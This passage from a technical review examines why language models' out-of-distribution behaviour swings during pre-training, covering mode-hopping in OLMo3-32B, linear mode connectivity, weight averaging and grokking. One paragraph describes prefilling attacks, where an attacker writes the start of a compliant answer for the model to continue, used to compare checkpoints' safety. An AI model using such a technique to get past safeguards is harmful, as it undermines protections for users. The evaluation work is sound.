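Wen and colleagues described the modes more cautiously in the paper than in the blog post. In the blog post, they called them distinct algorithms "implemented by distinct circuits" and wrote that the data in each pre-training window "decides which circuits win". In the paper's abstract, they wrote "computations" instead of "circuits" and "may decide" instead of "decides", although the introduction still has "determines". The softer wording fits the evidence better, because prompt tests record a model's answers, and two different answers don't have to come from two separate circuits.

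Experiments support the idea that limited capacity can cause abrupt changes. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained small language models on web text mixed with fictional biographies. A model with 410 million parameters memorised almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% of the data, but about 80% of the facts at 40%. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on data that was 20% biographies, saw each one about 3,000 times and still scored near zero. The threshold also appeared in the validation loss, so it isn't just an effect of counting exact answers.

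Their explanation treats the model as if it were packing a knapsack. It can store M bits, and it stores whatever reduces the average loss most. Let r be the biographies' share of the data and p the probability of meeting a given fact within that share. Each bit spent on biographies then reduces the loss by rp. A further bit spent on web text reduces it by (1 − r)·(−F′(M)), where F(M) is the lowest loss on web text that M bits allow. The biographies are worth storing only if

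rp > (1 − r)·(−F′(M)).

The change is abrupt because all the facts are equally frequent and so become worth storing at the same point. If the web-text loss follows the usual power law, F(M) = C + A·M^(−α), then −F′(M) = αA·M^(−α−1), so for small r the threshold share is proportional to 1/(p·M^(α+1)). Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. In a separate experiment with biographies of varying frequency, they measured an exponent of 1.152. With the predicted exponent, doubling a model's capacity would lower the threshold share to about 41% of its former value.

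This supports the idea that two kinds of content can compete for limited space, with a sharp threshold between winning and losing. It does not explain switching over time, because the theory describes a fully trained model, which has one best allocation for a given mixture and keeps it as long as the mixture stays the same. To explain mode-hopping, one must also assume that the model sits close to a threshold and that something keeps pushing it across.

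It is also doubtful that the circuits compete for storage. OLMo3-32B recovered to 81.7% on the arithmetic test within one checkpoint interval of its collapse, and its scores on math word problems stayed steady throughout. The model presumably still had the ability to subtract at 2.19 trillion tokens. If so, the circuits were competing for control of the output, which the knapsack model doesn't describe.

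There is better evidence that shallow patterns come first. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with up to 12 billion parameters. Early in training, the models' predictions mainly followed how common each word is. They then resembled the statistics of word pairs, and later those of longer sequences. Word frequency, sequence statistics and each word's similarity in meaning to its context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predicted probabilities.

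These phases occurred in nearly the same order across random seeds and three architectures. A language model's average behaviour is therefore very regular, even if its answers to particular conflict questions aren't. The models also moved away from the simplest statistics as they trained, whereas a mode-hopping model repeatedly returns to a shallow pattern.

### Shuffled data

The weakest premise is that the data in each window determines which circuits dominate. OLMo3's pre-training data were randomly shuffled, so two windows of 20 billion tokens should be almost identical in composition. Wen and colleagues rely on this similarity to rule out data sampling as a confounder. That argument is hard to reconcile with an explanation in which differences between the windows cause the switches.

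A rough calculation shows how different the windows could be. If a document has 1,000 tokens on average, a window contains 20 million documents. If one document in 10,000 strengthens arithmetic over the counting pattern, a window contains 2,000 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 45, or 2% of the mean. If only one in a million does, a window contains 20 on average, and the standard deviation is 22% of the mean. The explanation therefore works only if these documents are very rare and have a strong influence, or if the model is so close to a threshold that a 2% difference matters.

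The most recent batches can differ more than whole windows do. Ten steps of OLMo3-32B's training cover about 84,000 documents of this length, and the number of documents of a type that occurs once in 10,000 would vary by about 35%. This variation could matter if a model's behaviour depended mainly on the last few dozen steps. But the model would then switch many times between checkpoints, and the contents of a 20-billion-token window would not predict the switches.

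*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* reports that, even with shuffled data, the loss on individual texts can rise or fall suddenly while the overall loss declines smoothly. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compares ten training runs of a one-billion-parameter model, varying the initial weights and the order of the data. Benchmark scores that varied a lot between the last checkpoints of a run also tended to vary a lot between data orders. So the order of the data can affect a score even if no stretch of the data has an unusual composition.

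The best evidence for the data's role is an experiment by Wen and colleagues. They continued pre-training an intermediate OLMo3-32B checkpoint on three selections of data and tested it on the arithmetic prompts with answers that run 1, 2, 3. One selection was random, and the other two came from data that, in the original run, had pushed the model towards either the counting pattern or real arithmetic. The model kept switching when trained on random data, but it behaved more steadily and moved in the intended direction with either of the chosen selections.

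If all stretches of the data were interchangeable, choosing them by their earlier effect shouldn't work, so the result is a problem for the shuffling objection. But the experiment is small, with one test and one starting checkpoint, and the team calls it preliminary. Even if selected data can control a behaviour, random differences between stretches may be too small to have caused the original switches. A direct test would be to train several other checkpoints on the data between 2.17 and 2.19 trillion tokens. If that data caused the collapse, at least some of those checkpoints should collapse too.

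### Separate switches for separate tasks

The correlations between datasets don't support the idea, suggested by the name "mode-hopping", that the whole model is in one mode or the other. Wen and colleagues checked whether checkpoints that do well on one dataset also do well on another. The task in both SST-2 and IMDB is to judge whether a film review is positive, and both tests flip the labels in the same way. Yet the correlation between scores on the two was only 0.43, so scores on one account for about 18% of the variance in the other. Between sentiment and topic classification, the correlation was below 0.1.

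The team suspects that the shallow cues differ between the two datasets, because IMDB reviews are much longer than SST-2 snippets and contain more words, such as "happy" and "sad", that push the model towards the original label. To check this, they had the language model Claude paraphrase both datasets, which changes the wording but mostly keeps the cues. Scores on each dataset correlated strongly with scores on its paraphrases. This is also good evidence against random error in the scores, because independent errors wouldn't correlate across two wordings.

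If a single quantity in the weights controlled every switch as it rose and fell, the datasets should tend to switch together, at least when their thresholds are similar. The near-zero correlations between datasets fit better with many separate balances between a rule and a cue, each of which responds to different changes in the weights. Larger models had higher correlations, so the balances may become more connected as models grow.

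### Choosing a checkpoint

If checkpoints differ in how well they generalise, some should be better starting points for further training. Wen and colleagues inspected the results of their suite and picked two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did consistently well and one at 4.9 trillion that did consistently badly. They then trained both further in the same way.

After training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. The team also gave the checkpoints general training that included 1,000 safety examples, then tried prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of a compliant answer for the model to continue. The earlier checkpoint resisted 53% of the attacks and the later one 21%. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the others the team tried,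 including the final ones from pre-training and from the stage after it.

The difference on GPQA is less certain than the one on prefilling attacks. If each model answered each question once, the gap of 6.5 points would be about two standard errors on the full set of 448 questions, or about 1.4 on the commonly used subset of 198. For the mathematics, Wen and colleagues had to use supervised training on worked solutions. They report in the blog post that they first tried reinforcement learning but gave up because the model's chains of reasoning quickly collapsed.

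A bigger limitation is that the team chose two extreme checkpoints after seeing their scores on the suite. The comparison shows only that the scores predicted the outcome for this pair. Testing how well they predict in general would require giving the same further training to a few dozen checkpoints, chosen without looking at their scores, and correlating the scores with the results.

*No Second Run* also finds that a checkpoint's benchmark scores don't fully capture how much it will gain from further training, which leaves something for a better test to detect. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a median gap of 3.5 points between the best and worst checkpoints of a fine-tuning run, but adds that the best checkpoint's lead may be partly due to chance. For similar reasons, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical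 Prior* (2026) averages its results over several checkpoints. On the grammar test BLiMP, the differences it set out to measure were smaller than the variation within a single run.

### Measures of simplicity

Many researchers expect simpler solutions to generalise better. Mode-hopping offers a way to test this, because it supplies many checkpoints of the same model that generalise differently. Wen and colleagues calculated several measures of complexity from the models' activations and gradients on the test examples. One is the participation ratio,

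(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of a matrix that compares the examples with one another. If N eigenvalues are equal, the ratio is N. If one is much larger than all the others, it is close to 1, which suggests a simpler solution. Another measure is the largest eigenvalue's share of the total for the gradients, a rough indication of whether the curvature is concentrated in one direction.

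For each measure, they chose the layer where it correlated best with the probability of the correct answer. The average correlations in the blog post were 0.45 to 0.54. Choosing the best of many layers inflates these figures, and a random baseline reached 0.4 when its layer was chosen the same way. In the paper, Wen and colleagues give a wider range of 0.35 to 0.56, so some measures did no better than the baseline.

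The averages also hide large differences between datasets. The best positive correlation for the gradients' participation ratio was 0.95 on one dataset and 0.02 on another. The measure could correlate positively with generalisation in one layer and negatively in another. Even within a single layer, checkpoints that generalised well could have high or low values.

In the blog post, the team presented this as disproving the belief that simpler solutions generalise better. In the paper, they move the analysis to an appendix and conclude that no single measure of complexity captures generalisation. This more modest conclusion is easier to defend, because the measures describe activations and gradients on a small set of examples, and a solution could be simple in a way that none of them detects.

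## Rules that agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere

If two rules both fit all the training data, as in the two-weight model, researchers can tell which one a network follows only by testing it on other inputs. Pre-training a model as large as OLMo3-32B dozens of times to see how the outcome varies would be far too expensive. With small networks, researchers can build this ambiguity into the training data and repeat the run many times.

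Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small Transformers to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network could produce this question with a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, or with a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules disagree on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The linear rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while the hierarchical rule produces the correct question. If the rules agree on every training question and disagree on every OOD question, OOD accuracy is 0% under the linear rule and 100% under the hierarchical one.

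### One hundred copies of BERT

The first large body of evidence came from comparing finished networks rather than steps of one training run. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the pre-trained language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset where the task is to decide whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final classification layer.

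On new MNLI pairs, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two copies agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test that penalises shortcuts such as assuming that sentences made of the same words imply each other. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The copies' accuracy on such swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

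Ordinary variation between runs is much smaller. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-Base on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the test score was 0.80 percentage points, and an estimated 0.21 points remained after removing the variation due to the choice of test examples. BERT-Large was less stable, with a standard deviation of 2.08 points.

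The range of HANS scores doesn't measure how much the copies differed internally. The swapped sentences share one template, so a modest difference in how strongly two copies rely on word overlap could produce scores of 0% and 66%. McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss surface has many equally attractive minima. Testing this requires looking at the weights.

### The straight line between two networks

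A simple way to compare two networks of the same shape is to mix their weights. With weights θ_A and θ_B, each mixture is

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1.

The experimenter measures the loss at several values of α. If the loss rises above that of the two endpoints, a barrier separates the networks along the straight line. Otherwise, the networks have linear mode connectivity.

The two-weight model from the first section shows that connected networks can follow different rules. Every mixture of its settings (1, 0) and (0, 1) fits the training data, although the two settings disagree out of distribution. Networks that follow the same rule can also be separated by a barrier. Suppose a network computes u·v·x and the correct output is x. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give the same function, but the mixture halfway between them is (0, 0), which always outputs zero. Experiments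 are therefore needed to establish any link between barriers and rules.

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) looked for loss barriers between the 100 BERT copies. They took the five best and the five worst on the word-overlap part of HANS and measured the MNLI loss along straight lines between them in weight space. Networks within each group were well connected, but lines between the groups tended to cross a barrier. For each pair of copies, the team then computed the largest barrier on any segment of the line between them, and used these values to sort all 100 into clusters.

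The 12 copies in the smaller cluster averaged 9.6% on the word-overlap test, against 30.1% for the larger cluster, while the MNLI averages were 83.9% and 84.4%. Cluster membership predicted the HANS score much better than sharpness did. But even the larger, "generalising" cluster did worse than guessing, so the barrier separates heavy reliance on word overlap from somewhat lighter reliance. Juneja and colleagues found that the larger cluster also had its own shortcut, which requires some grasp of syntax. Its copies tended to treat any complete clause inside a sentence as implied by the sentence.

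The link is weaker on other tasks. On question paraphrases, the networks again formed two clusters, but the clusters' average F1 scores on the OOD test were close, at 0.436 and 0.424. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pre-trained for longer, did better on HANS. Its fine-tuned copies formed no clear clusters, although the barriers between them were about as high as those between the BERT copies. Barriers between networks therefore do not always correspond to differences in how they generalise.

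Juneja and colleagues also followed the paraphrase networks during fine-tuning. Some that started near the boundary between the clusters drifted towards the larger one, and those deep inside either cluster moved further in. The networks seem to settle into one cluster early, with no sign of repeated switching. If a barrier separated the two behaviours of OLMo3-32B, it is hard to see how the model could have crossed it so often without a visible rise in loss.

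However, a curved path can avoid the barrier. The team found curves connecting a BERT copy from one group to a copy from the other, along which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant while the loss on the word-overlap test rose to a peak. A model whose weights followed such a curve would change its OOD behaviour while its training loss barely changed.

### Runs that never settle

In the question-forming experiments, many runs did switch repeatedly. Qin and colleagues trained 50 networks on each data mixture for 300,000 steps and tested them every 2,000 steps. Training loss and in-distribution accuracy were smooth and nearly identical across runs. On the original dataset, every run reached 0% on the OOD questions around the time its training loss levelled off, so it had learned the linear rule first. OOD accuracy then began to rise, but in many runs it swung widely.

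To measure the swings, the team averaged the absolute change in OOD accuracy from one checkpoint to the next:

TV = (1/T) Σ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|,

where T is the number of checkpoints. One clean climb from 0% to 100% over 150 checkpoints gives 1/150, or about 0.007. Alternating between 0% and 80% at every checkpoint gives 0.8.

The training data determined how common the swings were. Alongside 50,000 ambiguous questions, each training set had 50,000 statements that the network only had to copy. Some were centre-embedded, with a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "my unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Others were right-branching, with any extra clause at the end. Copying centre-embedded statements pushed networks towards the hierarchical rule for questions, and copying right-branching ones pushed them towards the linear rule. Most runs settled when one type dominated, but more were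 unstable when the mixture was more balanced. Replacing even 1% of the centre-embedded statements with right-branching ones made the hierarchical rule much less likely.

Variety in sentence structure had a similar effect. With fewer than five distinct structures among the centre-embedded statements, training was stable, but the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures like those they had seen. With 50 or more, they reliably applied it everywhere. Between about five and 20, OOD accuracy oscillated.

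The runs that settled ended at either 0% or 100%, whatever the mixture of statement types. Qin and colleagues interpret this as a run becoming stable once it commits to one rule. By the threshold argument, though, two runs could fluctuate equally internally, and only the one near the boundary between the rules would look unstable. Measuring the margins would help distinguish these explanations.

The experiments bear on mode-hopping in two ways. The data mixture stayed the same throughout each run, so OOD accuracy can swing without any change in the training data. The learning rate fell linearly, yet some runs stayed unstable to the end, which is evidence against bouncing as the whole cause. However, the networks had four or six layers and a vocabulary of 72 words, and the team warns that the findings may not hold for larger models.

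### Averaging the weights along the way

Image classifiers show erratic OOD accuracy even when nobody designed the data to be ambiguous. In *Ensemble of Averages*, Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, on wildlife photographs from three of the four camera locations in the TerraIncognita dataset, then tested it on the fourth. Within a single run, accuracy was steady on held-out photographs from the training locations but jumped up and down at the new location.

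This matters for choosing a checkpoint, because in practice only the in-distribution score is available. The team measured the rank correlation between the two scores across the checkpoints of a run, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no correlation. The average was between 0.03 and 0.30, depending on the test location.

They then kept a running average of the weights from step 100 onwards and tested that average instead:

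θ̂ₜ = (θ₁₀₀ + θ₁₀₁ + … + θₜ)/(t − 99).

The rank correlations rose to between 0.52 and 0.90. Across the five datasets of the DomainBed benchmark, mean OOD accuracy rose from 64.0% to 66.5%, and combining the predictions of six averaged networks raised it to 68.0%.

Part of the gain in rank correlation comes from the averaging itself. By step 5,000, the newest weights make up only about 1/4,900 of the average, so the averaged network can't change quickly. Two curves that both rise smoothly will rank the checkpoints in nearly the same order, even if they rise for different reasons. Averaging also made the correlation worse in a few cases, including photographs in the PACS dataset, where it went from 0.09 to −0.38.

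The gain in accuracy needs a different explanation. Arpit and colleagues use the same expansion as Nishida and colleagues, but for the network's output instead of a test score, and they also measure the second-order term. For 1,000 test photographs, this term was close to zero compared with the logits, so averaging the weights gives roughly the same result as averaging the logits of all the earlier checkpoints. If a photograph has margins of 3, 3 and −1 at three checkpoints, only two of them classify it correctly, but averaging their logits gives the right answer because the average margin is positive. Averaging also makes the network consistently wrong on photographs that the individual checkpoints usually get wrong.

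The swings in OOD accuracy probably happened within one connected region of low loss, since averaging raised accuracy from 94.4% to 96.8% in a separate in-distribution test on PACS. If high barriers had separated the checkpoints, their average could have landed on a barrier and done badly. Juneja and colleagues suggest this as a reason why weight averaging works less well for text classifiers. Averaging does not make separate runs alike, since even with averaged weights, Arpit and colleagues could not reliably pick the best of several independent runs from their in-distribution scores.

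### A detour on the way to the right answer

OOD loss can also fall, rise and fall again in a model with no random batches, no excessively large steps and no lasting ambiguity. Yang, Park and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* for a network that learns to copy its input. Their model simplifies earlier experiments in "concept space", where each axis stands for a property such as size or colour.

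With two properties, the training inputs form one cluster around (μ₁, 0) and another around (0, μ₂). The OOD test is the unseen combination (μ₁, μ₂). The network computes f(x) = Wx, where W = UUᵀ and training adjusts U. W should end up as the identity matrix. Its diagonal entries w₁₁ and w₂₂ determine how much each property contributes to its own output, and the off-diagonal entry w₁₂, which equals w₂₁, determines how much each contributes to the other's output.

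Each property has a learning speed aₚ = σₚ² + μₚ²/2, where σₚ is the spread of the data along its axis. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the cross entry obeys

dw₁₂/dt = w₁₂[(a₁ + a₂) − ½w₁₁(3a₁ + a₂) − ½w₂₂(3a₂ + a₁)].

Take μ₁ = 2, μ₂ = 1 and a negligible spread, so that a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 0.5. Suppose that both diagonal entries start at 0.05 and the cross entry at 0.045. Solving the equations numerically gives these values:

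| Time | w₁₁ | w₂₂ | w₁₂ | Training loss | OOD loss at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 1.13 | 2.09 |
| 1.4 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 2.7 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 6.0 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

At first all the entries are small and the positive term dominates. The strong property's entry, w₁₁, grows fastest, followed by the cross entry. On the test input (2, 1), the cross entry adds 2 × 0.16 = 0.32 to the second output, which should be 1, so the OOD loss falls. This improvement is accidental, because the cross entry also produces 0.32 on the training input (2, 0), where the second output should be 0.

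Once w₁₁ passes roughly 0.75, the bracket turns negative and the cross entry shrinks. This removes an error on the training data, but the second output at the test point drops from 0.39 to 0.25 before the weak property's own entry has grown enough to compensate, so the OOD loss rises. Later, as w₂₂ approaches 1, the OOD loss falls and stays low. With more properties, the cycle of growth and suppression can repeat, which gives a loss curve with several descents. A one-layer version of the network learns each property independently and shows no such temporary rise in OOD loss.

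Yang and colleagues tested the prediction on a diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained on big red, big blue and small red circles. When they asked for a small blue circle, the output first shifted towards the property with the stronger signal and then recovered as training progressed, and the OOD error fell, rose and fell again.

Earlier work in this setting found a different cause of sudden shifts. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), the ability to handle unseen combinations of properties appeared rather suddenly because the network had to get every property right at once, so progress on the separate properties multiplied. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) adds that a network's path through concept space showed when it became able to control colour, but its loss and accuracy curves did not.

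The two-layer model is proof that smooth learning alone can cause a temporary drop in OOD performance. It explains mode-hopping less well, because nothing in it would make a trained network repeatedly forget and recover a rule. In the model, the drop comes early, while the training loss is still falling by a large factor, and each cycle ends when the network has learned another property.

### Walking through weight space at constant accuracy

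All these experiments follow training wherever it leads. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, instead moved trained networks deliberately along flat directions. Their method keeps the outputs close to those of the original network, θ₀, on a fixed set of inputs. It measures the discrepancy as

L(θ) = ½ E‖f_θ(x) − f_θ₀(x)‖².

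At θ₀ this loss and its gradient are both zero, so a small step changes it only through the Hessian. The walk then repeats the following operations:

1. Find the flat directions of L.
2. Take a step within those directions.
3. Take a few gradient steps on L to restore the outputs.
4. Find the flat directions again when they no longer fit the local surface.

The smallest test case was a recurrent network with 4,611 parameters and three memories, each of which had to hold the sign of the last pulse on its input. Undirected walks went in a random flat direction, while other walks followed the flat directions that most changed the network's internal activity. At the threshold the team used for undirected walks, about 96% of directions counted as flat. The original network stored each of its eight memory states as a fixed point, a pattern of activity that stays the same without input. After an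 undirected walk, the fixed points had disappeared and the activity kept drifting within eight separate regions, but the outputs were still correct.

The team then tested the original network and the endpoints of three walks, all with in-distribution accuracy of at least 0.99, on pulses unlike those in training. As pulses got weaker, the undirected endpoint and one steered endpoint lost accuracy before the original network did. With strong pulses, only the undirected endpoint lost accuracy. When pulses were rare, so that the network had to remember for longer, a steered endpoint lost accuracy first. Moving through weight space at nearly constant in-distribution accuracy can therefore change OOD behaviour, even when nobody chooses the direction for that purpose.

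However, constant accuracy is a looser condition than constant loss. Training had continued until the loss was below 0.00005, while the walks could go anywhere with a loss below 0.01, a limit 200 times as high. To check whether ordinary training would undo the changes, the team resumed it for 8,000 steps from the endpoints of the steered walks. The loss fell, but the networks stayed near those endpoints and kept the internal properties that the walks had produced. The experiment did not track accuracy on unusual pulses.

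Large internal changes also don't always alter OOD behaviour. In an image classifier with 22 million parameters, a walk changed the weights by only 1.3% but drastically reorganised the internal representations. On sketches, artistic renderings and a newer set of photographs, the classifier still got largely the same images right and wrong. It agreed with the original at least as well as networks that had repeated the last stage of training with a different random seed did.

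None of the walks shows that ordinary training moves the weights along flat directions. Huang and colleagues computed those directions and pushed the network along them, whereas a training step follows the gradient, which is weak in those directions. Weight decay and batch noise could still cause such movement over many steps. One could test this by taking two neighbouring checkpoints from an ordinary run with similar loss but very different OOD accuracy, splitting the difference between their weights into a flat part and a steep part, and adding each part separately to the first checkpoint. If the flat part alone reproduced the shift, it would show that ordinary training can also change OOD accuracy by moving the weights along flat directions.

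## Grokking: generalisation long after memorisation

Grokking is a rise in held-out accuracy long after training accuracy has reached its maximum. Unlike the switches in OLMo3-32B, it appears on test examples from the training distribution, and it usually happens only once. It occurs in networks small enough to analyse in detail, so researchers know much more about what changes inside them during the delay.

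Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small Transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic operations. In one table, for division modulo 97, each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. They trained the network on a random half of the equations. Training accuracy was almost perfect in under 1,000 steps, but held-out accuracy barely improved for the first 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up. The held-out loss rose until about step 100,000 and then began to fall.

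The delay depends heavily on how much of the table is used for training. When the training set contained 25% to 30% of the entries in a table of permutations of five objects, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would multiply the time by five to eight. With much larger training sets, held-out accuracy rises along with training accuracy.

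Researchers measure "long after" in different ways. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, count the steps between 99% training accuracy and 99% held-out accuracy. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) requires held-out accuracy to pass 95% at least 500 epochs after training accuracy reaches 100%. Some people drop the delay and call any sudden rise in generalisation grokking. Kaarel and Dmitry discuss both uses in *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, and Dmitry prefers the broader one because a network may learn a general circuit in the same way before or after it has finished memorising. In most of the networks he had studied, generalisation rose rapidly before training accuracy passed 50%. Those cases don't show why a network would improve after it already fits its training data, which is the puzzle under the narrower definition.

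### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the algorithm inside a one-layer Transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using AdamW with strong weight decay (λ = 1). Held-out accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs.

The network places numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds them by rotation. To add a and b, it carries out these operations:

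1. The embedding matrix, which turns each input symbol into a vector, maps a to cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b to cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is called the frequency.
2. The middle layers combine these values through the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
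4. The network adds up these cosines over several frequencies to get the logit of c.

The cosine in line 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because a + b − c is then a multiple of 113 and the angle is a whole number of turns.

Addition modulo 7 is small enough to work through by hand. Let a = 5 and b = 4, so that the right answer is 9 − 7 = 2. At frequency 1, each unit is a seventh of a turn. The cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The identities in line 2 give (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22 for the cosine of the sum and 0.97 for its sine. These are also the cosine and sine for the number 2. Line 3 then gives every answer a score at each frequency:

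| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

With frequency 1 alone, the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 score fairly close to the right one. Adding the other frequencies widens the gap, because the waves all peak at the right answer (constructive interference) and largely cancel elsewhere.

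The network for modulus 113 used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one of them, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. With all five at equal strength, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

The evidence that the network uses this algorithm is good. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in its logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. However, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that knowing which algorithm a trained network uses doesn't explain why gradient descent found one based on waves.

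### Progress before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present at earlier checkpoints. They used two main progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the waves at the five key frequencies, plus a constant, remain in the logits, and it falls as the general circuit improves. Excluded loss is the training loss after removing the key frequencies, so it measures how well the network could do by memorisation alone.

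For the first 1,400 epochs, excluded loss fell along with the training loss, because the network was memorising. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and held-out losses stayed flat. The network gradually came to rely on the general circuit even for examples it had memorised. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the sum of squared weights dropped sharply and the held-out loss suddenly fell. Nanda and colleagues call this last phase "cleanup", because weight decay was removing the remaining memorisation.

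The general circuit therefore took shape thousands of epochs before the jump. Held-out accuracy could stay low because the memorising circuit also produces logits for pairs outside the training set, and these can outweigh the general circuit's logits for the right answer. This resembles the earlier toy case, in which a rule of strength g competed with a misleading cue of strength c. In the grokking network, g grows and c later shrinks, so the margin g − c can cross zero quickly even if neither changes abruptly.

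Both measures require the frequencies of the finished network, so they can't show that a network is about to grok. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as typical of progress measures, which researchers usually derive from the completed mechanism and then apply to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

### A circuit that needs less weight

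Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why a network that already fits its training data would keep changing. Their argument has three premises:

1. Two kinds of circuit can fit the training data. One memorises the examples and the other computes the general rule.
2. The general circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally large logits with a smaller weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights).
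3. The network learns the general circuit more slowly.

One theory of grokking treats weight decay as a penalty on large weights, added to the cross-entropy loss. Once every training answer is right, the cross-entropy loss can still fall if the logits grow, but larger logits need larger weights, which increase the penalty. The general circuit can produce the same logits as the memorising circuit with a smaller penalty. The memorising circuit dominates early on because it is faster to learn, but training then gradually shifts weight to the general circuit, which reduces the total loss.

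Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation where two fixed lookup tables replaced the circuits. With all three premises in place, the simulation grokked. When both tables were equally quick to learn, the delay disappeared. When the general table was less efficient than the other, the held-out loss never fell.

The second premise holds only if there is enough data. A memorising circuit needs more weight norm for each additional example, but a general circuit already handles new examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that to produce logits of a certain size, the general circuit needs 300 units of squared norm for any dataset and the memorising circuit needs 0.2 units per example. The memorising circuit then needs less norm than the general one below 1,500 examples and more above. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size.

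To test the premise, they trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and others on datasets large enough to produce almost purely general circuits. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logits, while the general networks did not, although their norm varied a lot between random seeds.

The theory also predicts that a network that has grokked will lose its generalisation if it continues training on too few examples. Experiments confirmed this, with final held-out accuracy dropping sharply around the critical dataset size. The drop came at almost exactly the same size for every strength of weight decay tested, as the theory predicts, because stronger decay speeds up the shift but doesn't change which circuit is more efficient.

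Close to the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of both circuits. The team trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, and at least six ended with middling accuracy. This supports the theory less strongly than the other results do, because the theory also allowed for networks always ending up with one circuit or the other.

The main problem for the argument is that networks can grok without weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run on division, although in other experiments weight decay more than halved the data their networks needed. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent itself may also favour efficient circuits. That would explain grokking without weight decay, but they did not test it.

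### From lazy to rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer an explanation that doesn't need weight decay. Training is "lazy" if the network can fit the data while its weights w stay so close to their starting point w₀ that

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀),

where f(w, x) is the network's output on input x and the gradient is with respect to the weights. The network then acts as a linear model. The gradients at w₀ are its features, and training only decides how to combine them. In "rich" training, the gradients themselves change, so the network learns new features.

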